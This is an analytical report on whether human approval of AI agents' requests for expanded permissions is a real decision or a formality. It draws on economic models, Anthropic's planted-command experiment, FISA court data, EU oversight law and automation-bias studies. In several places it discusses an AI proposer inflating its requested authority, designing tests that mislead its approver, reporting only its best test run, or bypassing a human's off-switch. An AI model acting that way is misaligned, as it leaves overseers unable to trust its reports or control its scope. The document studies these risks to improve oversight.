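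All of this assumes that an uninformed approver prefers the proposer's favourite to no change, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote how much depends on that assumption. In the earlier example, with gains of 10 and losses of 20, an uninformed approver should say yes only if more than two-thirds of requests are good. At 70% she approves, and real authority passes to the proposer. At 60% the average request is worth −2, so she should refuse until somebody shows her that this one is better than average. If the proposer can supply evidence that she can verify, she can use her right to refuse to obtain it, even if she starts out knowing nothing.

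### Who sets the size of the request

A proposer usually chooses how much to request as well as when. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this power in local votes on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, puts one figure to the voters, who can accept or reject it but cannot propose another. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law sets in advance.

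The reasoning is simplest with one approver. Suppose authority runs along a scale, the approver's ideal level is 4 and the system now has 1. She dislikes having too much on the scale exactly as much as having too little. The present level is three steps from her ideal, so she will accept any offer that is no more than three steps away on the other side. A take-it-or-leave-it offer of 7 therefore passes. (At exactly 7 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count that as a yes.) If the system already has 3, only offers up to 5 pass. For any starting point below her ideal:

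highest offer that passes = 2 × ideal − status quo

Romer and Rosenthal need only assume that each voter has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. The figures of 7 and 5 also require the approver to dislike excess and missing authority equally. If each step of excess authority hurt the approver twice as much as each missing step, the highest offers would be 5.5 and 4.5, but the proposer could still get more when the status quo was worse for the approver.

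The proposer loses this advantage if the approver can amend the proposal. If she can answer an offer of 7 with a counter-offer of 4, she gets 4 from either starting point. A user can amend in this sense if she can shorten or narrow a proposed rule before saving it. If she can only answer "yes" or "no", the system may end up with almost twice the authority she wanted it to have, even if she is perfectly informed and makes no mistakes.

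The result implies that a strict default can help the proposer get more. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The best size for the new bridge does not depend on how bad the old one is, but voters with a very bad bridge will approve a larger replacement than voters with a tolerable one. Romer and Rosenthal were also wary of zero-base budgeting, which requires a public agency to justify its whole budget afresh. If the agency still writes the proposal, the threat of having no budget may help it get a larger one. A strict sandbox that keeps a user from finishing her work could likewise make her accept a very broad rule. Permissions that lapse completely at each review might do the same, if the system drafts the renewal.

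This depends heavily on what other options the user has. Codex also lets a user approve a single command, so someone who refuses the saved rule for `git push` can still publish the fix. That option raises the value of the user's fallback, perhaps from 1 to 3 on the scale, and makes a broad rule easier to turn down, so it is useful even to users who rarely choose it.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using Oregon school districts. Without a vote, a district could spend no more than a sum based on its 1916 budget, raised by 6% a year. Districts with a small 1916 base therefore faced a much worse fallback if voters rejected the proposed budget. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, these districts would be spending more by the 1970s than districts with a large base. That difference would be hard to explain if voters simply got the budget they wanted. They were still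 preparing the statistical work in 1978, so their paper doesn't report a result.

A user who can say no and wait for a better offer is in a stronger position than these voters, who vote once. The proposer in the theory also knows exactly what the voters will accept. If it were less certain, it would have to weigh a larger request against a higher risk of refusal. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers uncertain turnout and a series of votes. For a coding agent, the proposer's advantage depends on whether a refusal leads to a narrower request or only to an unfinished job. Reversing a grant is harder in either case, because once authority is above 4, a proposer that wants more has no reason to offer less.

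### Who chooses the evidence

An approver who demands evidence is better off than one who signs blindly, but she may have to accept whatever test the proposer designs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much the designer gains from choosing the test. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which investigation to run and must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

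Suppose that 30% of the expansions a system requests are warranted, and that the approver will agree only if she is at least 50% confident that a request is warranted. She refuses everything if she has no evidence, and approves 30% of requests if she sees the results of a perfect test. The system can get more approvals with a test that passes every warranted request and three-sevenths of the unwarranted ones. Out of 100 requests, 30 warranted and 30 unwarranted ones then pass. A request that passes is exactly 50% likely to be warranted, so the approver agrees, and the system gets approval 60% of the time.

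No test could do better against an approver who reasons correctly. If she requires a confidence of t, at least a share t of the requests she approves must be warranted, and only a share p of all requests are. When p is below t:

highest approval rate = p/t

Here that is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The approver has not misunderstood anything, but the test makes her no more accurate than refusing everything, which would be right about 70 requests in 100. With the test, she correctly approves the 30 warranted requests and correctly refuses 40 of the 70 unwarranted ones, so she is also right about 70. She looks discriminating on paper because she refuses 57% of the unwarranted requests and none of the warranted ones. She is also a large improvement on letting the system grant itself everything, which would be right only 30 times in 100.

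A weak check by the approver helps if the proposer has already fixed its test or cannot predict what she will look at. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little further information would benefit the judge once she has seen the prosecutor's result. In the example, if the approver could spot a tenth of the unwarranted requests that passed, she would be right 73 times in 100 instead of 70. But a proposer that can predict the check can loosen its test to compensate. It lets through slightly more unwarranted requests, the approver removes the surplus, and she again approves 60% and is right 70 times in 100. By the same arithmetic, the proposer can cancel the benefit of her check unless the check catches more than 57% of unwarranted requests by itself.

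Raising the standard of proof helps more. An approver who requires 90% confidence will approve at most one-third of requests (0.3/0.9). Nine in ten of those approvals are warranted, and she decides correctly about 97% of the time. But this standard is hard to keep, because a request that is 80% likely to be warranted is still worth approving when it arrives. A proposer that expects her to give way will design its test to meet the lower standard.

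These results assume that the proposer cannot hide or distort an unfavourable result. An agent that runs a test twenty times and reports only the best run breaks this assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption roughly holds when outsiders can see the test's design, as with drug trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. Kamenica (2019) adds that the outcome is the same if the proposer publicly chooses how much to learn and may then withhold results, so long as the approver can verify whatever the proposer discloses. Breaking the assumption does not help the proposer against a rational approver, whose maximum approval rate is still 60%. But if an approver takes every pass at face value, a proposer could win approval every time by giving her a test that nothing fails.

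Somebody also has to list the possible states of the world before calculating anything. "Guilty or innocent" is an easy list, but Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the theory to persuasive AI and expects such a list to be practically impossible to write in most cases. "Warranted or unwarranted" has much the same problem, because whether a rule for `git push` is warranted depends on future uploads. The 60% is therefore better treated as an illustration of how far honest evidence can mislead than as an estimate for any real product.

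Often the proposer has no test to show, only a sentence of explanation. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the listener's will be vague, reporting only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose the right level of authority is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the proposer always wants 0.1 more than the approver does. The most informative message the approver can believe is whether the right level is above or below 0.3, because any finer report would tempt the proposer to exaggerate. The closer their preferences, the finer the report can be. If the only question is yes or no and the proposer always wants yes, its words carry no information. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives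 the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are and gets the same answer from everyone. A Codex request shows the actual command beside a one-sentence reason, and that reason is cheap talk unless the user can check it.

### Whether to keep the power to refuse

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that an approver who knows little and gets vague advice is often better off letting the expert decide. Handing over control works better than relying on advice as long as the conflict between the approver's and the expert's interests is small relative to the approver's uncertainty. The paper also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the approver worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Taken at face value, these findings count against letting a system recommend more authority for itself but not grant it.

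But the comparison depends on how large the conflict is, and the person approving an AI agent's request may not know. In Dessein's terms, an approver who thinks the conflict is probably small but might be extreme has a reason to keep the veto. Aghion and Tirole similarly note that a boss should keep formal authority if the subordinate might otherwise impose very bad decisions.

The need for consent can also improve what the expert learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to investigate. If he will make the decision himself, he looks only for the option that suits him best. If he has to advise someone else, she will discount advice based on that kind of research, so under some conditions he gathers information that is equally useful to both of them. She then does better by keeping the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss's authority could reduce the amount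 of research, whereas here it changes the direction of the research in her favour. It is an open question which effect is stronger for an AI agent, but a developer who can set the agent's effort by instruction has less reason to worry about a reduction in research.

Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate starts a project without prior approval. The boss can stop it later, but stopping it causes some loss, so she intervenes only when letting it continue would cause a greater one. This preserves more initiative than prior approval and more control than full delegation. It suits permissions whose misuse the user can undo, such as editing files under version control, but works badly for sending out confidential data.

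### When the proposer has no stake in the answer

A superintendent gains from a larger budget and a prosecutor gains from a conviction, but a coding agent draws no salary and may gain nothing from a saved rule. If so, it has no reason to exaggerate, design a flattering test, or prefer 7 to 4 when it drafts a request, and its one-sentence explanations are as reliable as its knowledge.

The gap in knowledge remains, however. The proposer's 81% share of decisions depended on who was informed, so it would be the same for a proposer that had no interests of its own. An approver whose system has a level of 1 accepts anything up to 7, so a careless draft of 6.5 passes as easily as a calculated one. A test that lets through three-sevenths of unwarranted requests does the same damage whether somebody designed it to or wrote it in a hurry. The overconfident robot in the off-switch game shared the human's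 interests but still preferred to bypass her.

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate who gets no private benefit from any project makes no effort, because his wage is fixed. Software with no stake of its own needs instructions or training to make it do the work, and whoever supplies them may have a stake. A company that wants fewer interruptions in its product could favour broad rules, even if the agent has no stake in them. Training that rewards approved requests would also push the agent towards broad rules.

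A single prompt cannot show which kind of proposer wrote it, but many prompts together might. Honest mistakes about scope should sometimes lead to rules that are too narrow. If the agent or its developer has a stake in the outcome, the mistakes should mostly favour more authority.

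## How to tell a decision from a formality

A record of many answers can also show what kind of approver gave them, if somebody measures the right thing. The approval rate is the easiest to measure, but it is surprisingly uninformative.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Suppose a system makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad. A careful approver refuses 18 of the bad requests and, by mistake, 10 good ones. A careless approver refuses 28 requests at random. Both approve 97.2% of requests, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell which approver is careful.

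| | Careful approver | Careless approver, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests approved | 972 | 972 |
| Bad requests refused, out of 20 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Good requests refused, out of 980 | 10 | 27.44 |
| Discrimination | 0.89 | 0 |

The careless approver catches, on average, about half of one bad request. Discrimination is the refusal rate for bad requests minus the refusal rate for good ones. For the careful approver it is 18/20 − 10/980, or about 0.89. The careless approver refuses 2.8% of both kinds, so her discrimination is zero and her approval is a formality, even though she says no 28 times.

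The approval rate hides this because bad requests are rare. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, r the share of good requests that the approver refuses, and d her discrimination. Her overall refusal rate is then:

r + bd

When b is 0.02, going from no discrimination to perfect discrimination changes the refusal rate by at most two percentage points. An approver who refuses slightly more good requests can produce the same change without catching any bad ones.

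The approval rate can still show that an approver is screening poorly. An approver who accepts everything isn't separating good requests from bad ones. If the share of bad requests is roughly known, an approver who refuses a smaller share must be missing some. For example, if 2% of requests are bad and she refuses 1%, she catches at most half of them.

Measuring discrimination directly requires knowing which requests were bad, and in ordinary use nobody has a list of them. An experimenter can plant requests that are bad by design. A few are enough to distinguish the two approvers above, since the careful one would miss two planted requests in a row only 1% of the time and the careless one 94% of the time. Distinguishing a mediocre approver from a poor one would take far more.

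Standing permissions are harder to label as good or bad than single actions, because the label depends on what the system later does with them. An experimenter could still plant a rule that is indefensible from the start, such as standing permission to run `python3`.

### What an approver needs

When nobody can label the requests, an outsider can still check the approver's working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases in which the necessary conditions were missing. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four requirements from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It also discusses time and expertise. An approver of new authority can already intervene, because nothing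 happens without her consent. She still needs information, time and competence, and she must be able to refuse with little harm to herself.

The person approving a change is informed if she knows what it would allow. The scope of a saved rule for `git push` isn't hidden, but if the prompt shows only the prefix, she has to work out the scope herself.

The time she needs depends on what she has to judge. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether it shows a driving offence. Approving one push is closer to the quick check, while approving the rule is closer to judging the offence.

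Even professionals with full legal powers can lack competence. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed its recommendations uncritically.

The effort and risk of refusing are easy to overlook because they don't appear on the screen. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office could recognise a wrong classification and still let it stand, so her discrimination, as measured above, could be close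 to zero even if her judgment was excellent.

Someone who refuses a coding agent's request is usually left with an unfinished job and has to find another way to finish it. An employee may also worry about having to explain the refusal if the request later turns out to have been sensible. The EDPS notes the same fear among people who supervise automated decisions.

An approver may have all of this and still not use it. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a fair AI system and others from a biased one. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These cases all concern decisions about individual people rather than about a system's own authority.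 Most are case histories without a measured error rate, so they are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it does.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a large experiment with planted requests. It also explains why Anthropic changed the default to auto mode, which has an automated reviewer, or "classifier".

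Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. By itself, the figure is consistent with both the careful and the careless approver in the table.

The comparison with plans is more informative, because it shows that users are willing to refuse Claude something. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a command can, such as being too ambitious, addressing the wrong problem, or leaving out a step the user cares about. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since Claude can revise it before carrying it out. The gap between 39% and 3% could therefore reflect worse plans as well as less attention to prompts.

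In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

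Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, which suggests that those were harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. People therefore add little protection to this classifier, at least when they review commands in the ordinary stream of prompts.

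The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the most obvious explanation for the testers' decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so if hasty testers got through more prompts, part of the drop could reflect differences between testers.

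Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, we can't tell from the 13.6% whether every tester might have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or whether one tester in seven reads everything and the others read nothing. An employer would want to know which, because in the second case it could assign approvals to the people who read.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to real work. The testers were in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful with their own files. On the other hand, knowing they were being watched could have made them more careful than usual. The command was also clearly dangerous, and a subtler one would presumably have got past even more of them. Finally, Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, and the planted commands were of a kind that its classifier exists to block. These caveats make the exact size of the gap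 between people and the classifier uncertain, though they seem unlikely to make 13.6% reassuring.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe prompts, which is one of the two rates needed to calculate discrimination. Their discrimination was 0.136 if they never refused safe prompts, and about 0.11 if they refused 3% of them, which is about the overall refusal rate in ordinary use.

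The formula from the off-switch example, 7(1 − r) − 6m, gives a rough estimate of the value of asking an approver like these testers. They approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so m = 0.864. With r = 0, the most generous assumption, asking is worth about 1.8, not far above the 1 for approving everything. After 50 prompts, with m at 0.95, the value falls to 1.3. These figures are only illustrative, because they keep the example's assumption that 30% of requests are bad and apply an error rate for single commands to a lasting permission.

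The result also changes how to interpret the 3% refusal rate in ordinary use. If 2% of real prompts are dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, only about one refusal in eleven would concern a dangerous command. In the rest, users would be refusing safe commands, perhaps because they wanted the work done differently.

Nobody in Anthropic's experiment had to approve a standing permission, so the study doesn't show how carefully users would review one. They might give a proposed rule the attention they give plans, since it comes up less often than a command, or they might approve it out of habit, as they do commands.

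### A court that approves almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do, but there is much better reason to think it is making decisions. The government asks the court for authority to conduct electronic surveillance or physical searches for foreign intelligence, and the target does not take part. An order allows many acts of collection, but only for a limited time and under stated conditions, so it falls between a single exception and a standing permission.

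The Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved collection in all 250 and modified the proposed orders in 8. On these figures, the court's review looks like a formality.

The same letter gives a different count, based on proposed applications, which the government must normally submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. In 2025 the government submitted 257 of these, for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full, so it did not grant 39% as proposed. These figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which Congress has required since 2015. They include cases in which the government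 withdrew or changed a proposal after learning that the court would not grant it as it stood.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described in two letters to the Senate what happens between the proposed application and the final one. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the proposed application, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge may then ask for more facts, hold a hearing, shorten the period of surveillance or add reporting duties. The staff lawyer tells the government which way the judge is leaning, and the government decides whether to amend the application, argue for it or drop it. By the time the government submits a final application, it usually knows how the judge will rule.

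Walton therefore objected to press reports of an approval rate above 99%. He wrote that 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013 involved substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions, not counting typographical corrections. He added that whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgment call. He also pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases refuse even less often, failing to authorise only 5 of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012.

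A demanding approver can thus produce a high approval rate. The government's lawyers have little reason to submit anything they know the court will reject. The same could happen with Codex, whose model has instructions not to propose a rule for `python3`. If the model follows them, users will see fewer bad proposals, and their approval rate should rise without any change in how careful they are.

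But the number of modifications, like the number of refusals, does not measure how well a court tells justified applications from unjustified ones. Modifications show that somebody read the applications, but a judge could shorten the duration of every fourth order without ever stopping surveillance that lacked a proper basis. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in CIO, called the 2013 data "practically useless" without a deeper sense of what the court's pushback consisted of, and doubted that the pushback was very forceful.

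To tell whether an approval was a decision or a formality, one needs applications that were later found to be bad. The best-known are the four surveillance applications that targeted Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved all four. The government later notified the court of material misstatements and omissions, according to the court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information*. The Justice Department concluded that at least two of the applications had not established probable cause to believe that Page was acting as an agent of a foreign power.

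The Justice Department's inspector general then checked whether the problem was wider by auditing 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019 (DOJ OIG, 2021). The FBI's Woods Procedures require a file that supports the factual statements in each application. The department found 209 errors in the applications and considered 4 of them material. In over 200 further instances, the file lacked adequate support, but the FBI and the department later found it elsewhere. An article in Lawfare disputes how much this matters, describing the errors as mostly technical and saying that none affected the court's ruling on any application.

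The audit cannot yield a discrimination score because it covered only approved applications, which leaves out any bad ones the court rejected. Together with the Page case, however, it suggests that discrimination may be high for defects visible in the request and close to zero for defects in the facts behind it. A judge can see that an application asks for too long a period or fails to meet a legal requirement, but she cannot easily see that the FBI has left out a fact, since the FBI supplies the facts and nobody speaks for the target.

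A Codex user is in a similar position. If she knows the command, she can notice that a proposed prefix is too broad, but it is much harder for her to judge from the prompt whether the model's one-sentence reason is true. Testing her with reckless commands would measure only the easier skill.

### What the law counts as a human decision

European law already distinguishes decisions made by a person from automated ones that a person merely signs. The two main provisions cover decisions that affect people, such as refusing a loan. They don't address a system that requests more authority, so their tests apply to an agent's permissions only by analogy.

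Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, with exceptions for certain contracts, decisions authorised by law, and consent. Human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article, because otherwise companies could avoid the restriction by hiring somebody to sign. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the exact level of involvement required remains unclear, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

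The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this question in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores lenders used to decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court asked whether the lender's final decision was decisively based on the automated score. If it was, Article 22 can apply even if the person responsible for the loan has full power to decide otherwise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority, not only who had formal authority.

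The SCHUFA test comes close to the idea of a formality, but it measures how strongly the outcome depends on the machine's output, whereas discrimination measures how strongly it depends on the merits. When the machine is usually right, a conscientious reviewer will usually agree with it, and her agreement may look like dependence. Cases in which the machine is wrong would show whether she is judging the merits or following the machine.

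Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, these articles cover information, competence and part of what makes it practical for overseers to refuse. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for identifying people from biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

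None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. Most coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, since its listed uses are in areas such as education and asylum.

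Enforcement will be difficult even then. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is a state of mind, and that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because showing a bias usually takes many data points. A court normally has one case before it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, for instance by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly to involve thought.

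Courts may also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. The employer may still consider the process fair, and discrimination law uses criteria different from both. Without agreement on which outputs were bad, nobody can calculate how often a reviewer caught them.

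The Act's focus on automation bias might also encourage the wrong remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers could design systems that make reviewers reject too much, for example by displaying doubts about every output. Such a system would look safer by its number of refusals, but if the extra refusals fell equally on good and bad outputs, reviewers would be no better at telling them apart.

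The EDPS's definitions focus on outcomes more directly than the statutes do, though the EDPS offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality. It calls oversight effective when it has a tangible positive effect on results. Oversight by someone who reads every case but improves nothing would meet neither definition.

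But the EDPS also has to work with the figures that organisations collect. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS fairly comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about the officers' independent judgment. To learn more, the auditors would need to know what officers did when VioGén was wrong.

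While that remains unknown, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as though it were acting autonomously wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations, and design their oversight accordingly. For a coding agent, this would mean setting the ceiling on its authority on the assumption that the user will approve whatever it requests.

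## How well people judge what an automated system proposes

In experiments with planted errors, pilots, doctors and nurses have usually caught some of a machine's bad proposals. They have also turned down a fair number of good ones. Assuming that a user will approve everything is therefore cautious planning, but it probably overstates the problem. Most of these experiments concern a single action or piece of advice, so applying them to a lasting change in authority takes some further argument.

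### When the machine offers to take over

A few experiments come close to the subject because the computer proposes a change in its own role. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, gave 40 people a simulated air traffic control task to do while watching a gauge. The computer treated poor performance on the gauge as a sign of overload, and either automated part of the air traffic task or suggested doing so. Everyone outside a control group did one trial of each kind. While the automation was running, people did better on the air traffic task if the computer had suggested the change than if it had imposed it.

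Clamann found no sign that asking people for consent interfered with their work when the automation took over analysis or decision making. Clamann had expected it to, because people would have to weigh the suggestion on top of an already demanding task.

Clamann's supervisor, David Kaber, had found a roughly similar drawback in an earlier and much smaller experiment. Six students removed targets from a radar-like screen while watching a gauge. When a student's performance on the gauge fell more than 20% below its usual level, the computer beeped and displayed a message to use automation. When performance recovered, it displayed a message to return to manual control. One group had to obey the messages, and the other could ignore them. The group that had to obey did better during manual control, perhaps because its members didn't have to keep deciding whether to switch.

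The students who could choose also seemed to pay more attention to suggestions to automate than to suggestions to take the task back. The experimenters guessed that suggestions to automate confirmed what the students already wanted to do, and that the students saw no need for manual control once the automation was running. Six students are far too few to establish that this holds more widely, but if it does, people will accept expansions of a system's authority more readily than reductions, even when the same system recommends both on the same grounds.

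In both experiments the extra authority was temporary, and neither included deliberately bad suggestions. The experiments show how asking for consent affects the work, but not whether people refuse bad suggestions.

### Pilots who consented to the wrong thing

The best evidence on how well people judge an automated system's proposals comes from aviation. Under what engineers call management by consent, the automation proposes an action and cannot take it until the pilot agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents each. During each descent, air traffic control sent instructions, known as clearances, for the aircraft's automation to carry out. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot object.

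Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) divides such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect, perhaps by doing more or less than she intended.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

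In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) writes that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all their instruments. They look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, which is a poor way to notice anything else it does. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude restriction programmed for the descent. Deleting them makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is beside the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow the restrictions, and pilots often don't notice that they are gone.

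Similarly, a user who checks only that a saved rule for `git push` will let them push today's fix has no reason to notice that the rule also allows forced pushes.

Some errors were harder to notice when the machine prepared the action. Olson describes a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer so that pilots didn't have to type them. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to spot an impossible descent. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot. A coding agent that drafts its own rule also saves its user typing, and she may likewise know less about what she has approved.

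More suspicion would not necessarily have helped, because a pilot can distrust the automation without knowing where to look. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson reports that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation.

In a survey, 206 airline pilots nevertheless strongly preferred management by consent, in which the system asks before acting, over both systems that act unless the pilot objects and full automation. The reason they gave most often was control. Taylor, Garcia and colleagues found a similar preference among people who looked at photos and videos of driving scenes and said how they would divide the tasks between themselves and an automated car.

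When time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical, the pilots leaned towards letting the automation act unless they objected. This seems sensible for minor tasks, but it is more problematic under time pressure, when Olson and Sarter's pilots also caught fewer conflicts. A hurried pilot may lose little protection by giving up her right to consent, mainly because she is less likely to spot a conflict before consenting.

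### What people do with wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields and report that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors working alone were wrong in 20 cases out of 100, they would be wrong in about 25 when given wrong advice.

Some individual experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, some of which the experimenters had made wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of images with correct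 suggestions and 20% of images with wrong ones. The most experienced readers did so for 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Neighbouring categories on the scale can be hard to tell apart, which may have made the errors easy to accept. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing.

Larger and more realistic studies fall in between. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

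*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports both of the rates needed to calculate discrimination. In the experiment, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short fictional cases. A language model had written a diagnosis and recommendation for every case, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each one, participants learned whether they had been right and gained or lost points.

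| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendations | 568 | 112 |
| Wrong recommendations | 374 | 374 |

They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the correct ones, so their discrimination was about 0.34. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true figure could be from 0.30 to 0.40, depending on which cases those answers belonged to. Their discrimination was far below the careful approver's 0.89 in the earlier example, but well above the 0.11 to 0.14 of the testers who faced a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. In the off-switch formula, the value of asking approvers like these would be about 2.8, compared with 1 for approving everything and 7 for perfect judgment.

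The comparison with Anthropic's testers isn't quite fair. Choudhury's participants knew their task was to judge recommendations, about half of the recommendations they saw were wrong, and they received constant feedback. A user of a coding agent has none of these advantages. But most of the participants were nurses judging diagnoses, which is not their usual job, whereas many users of coding agents are programmers.

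Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in bad advice does not mean people will reject it. An approver's vague doubt is of little use unless it leads her to check or refuse the request.

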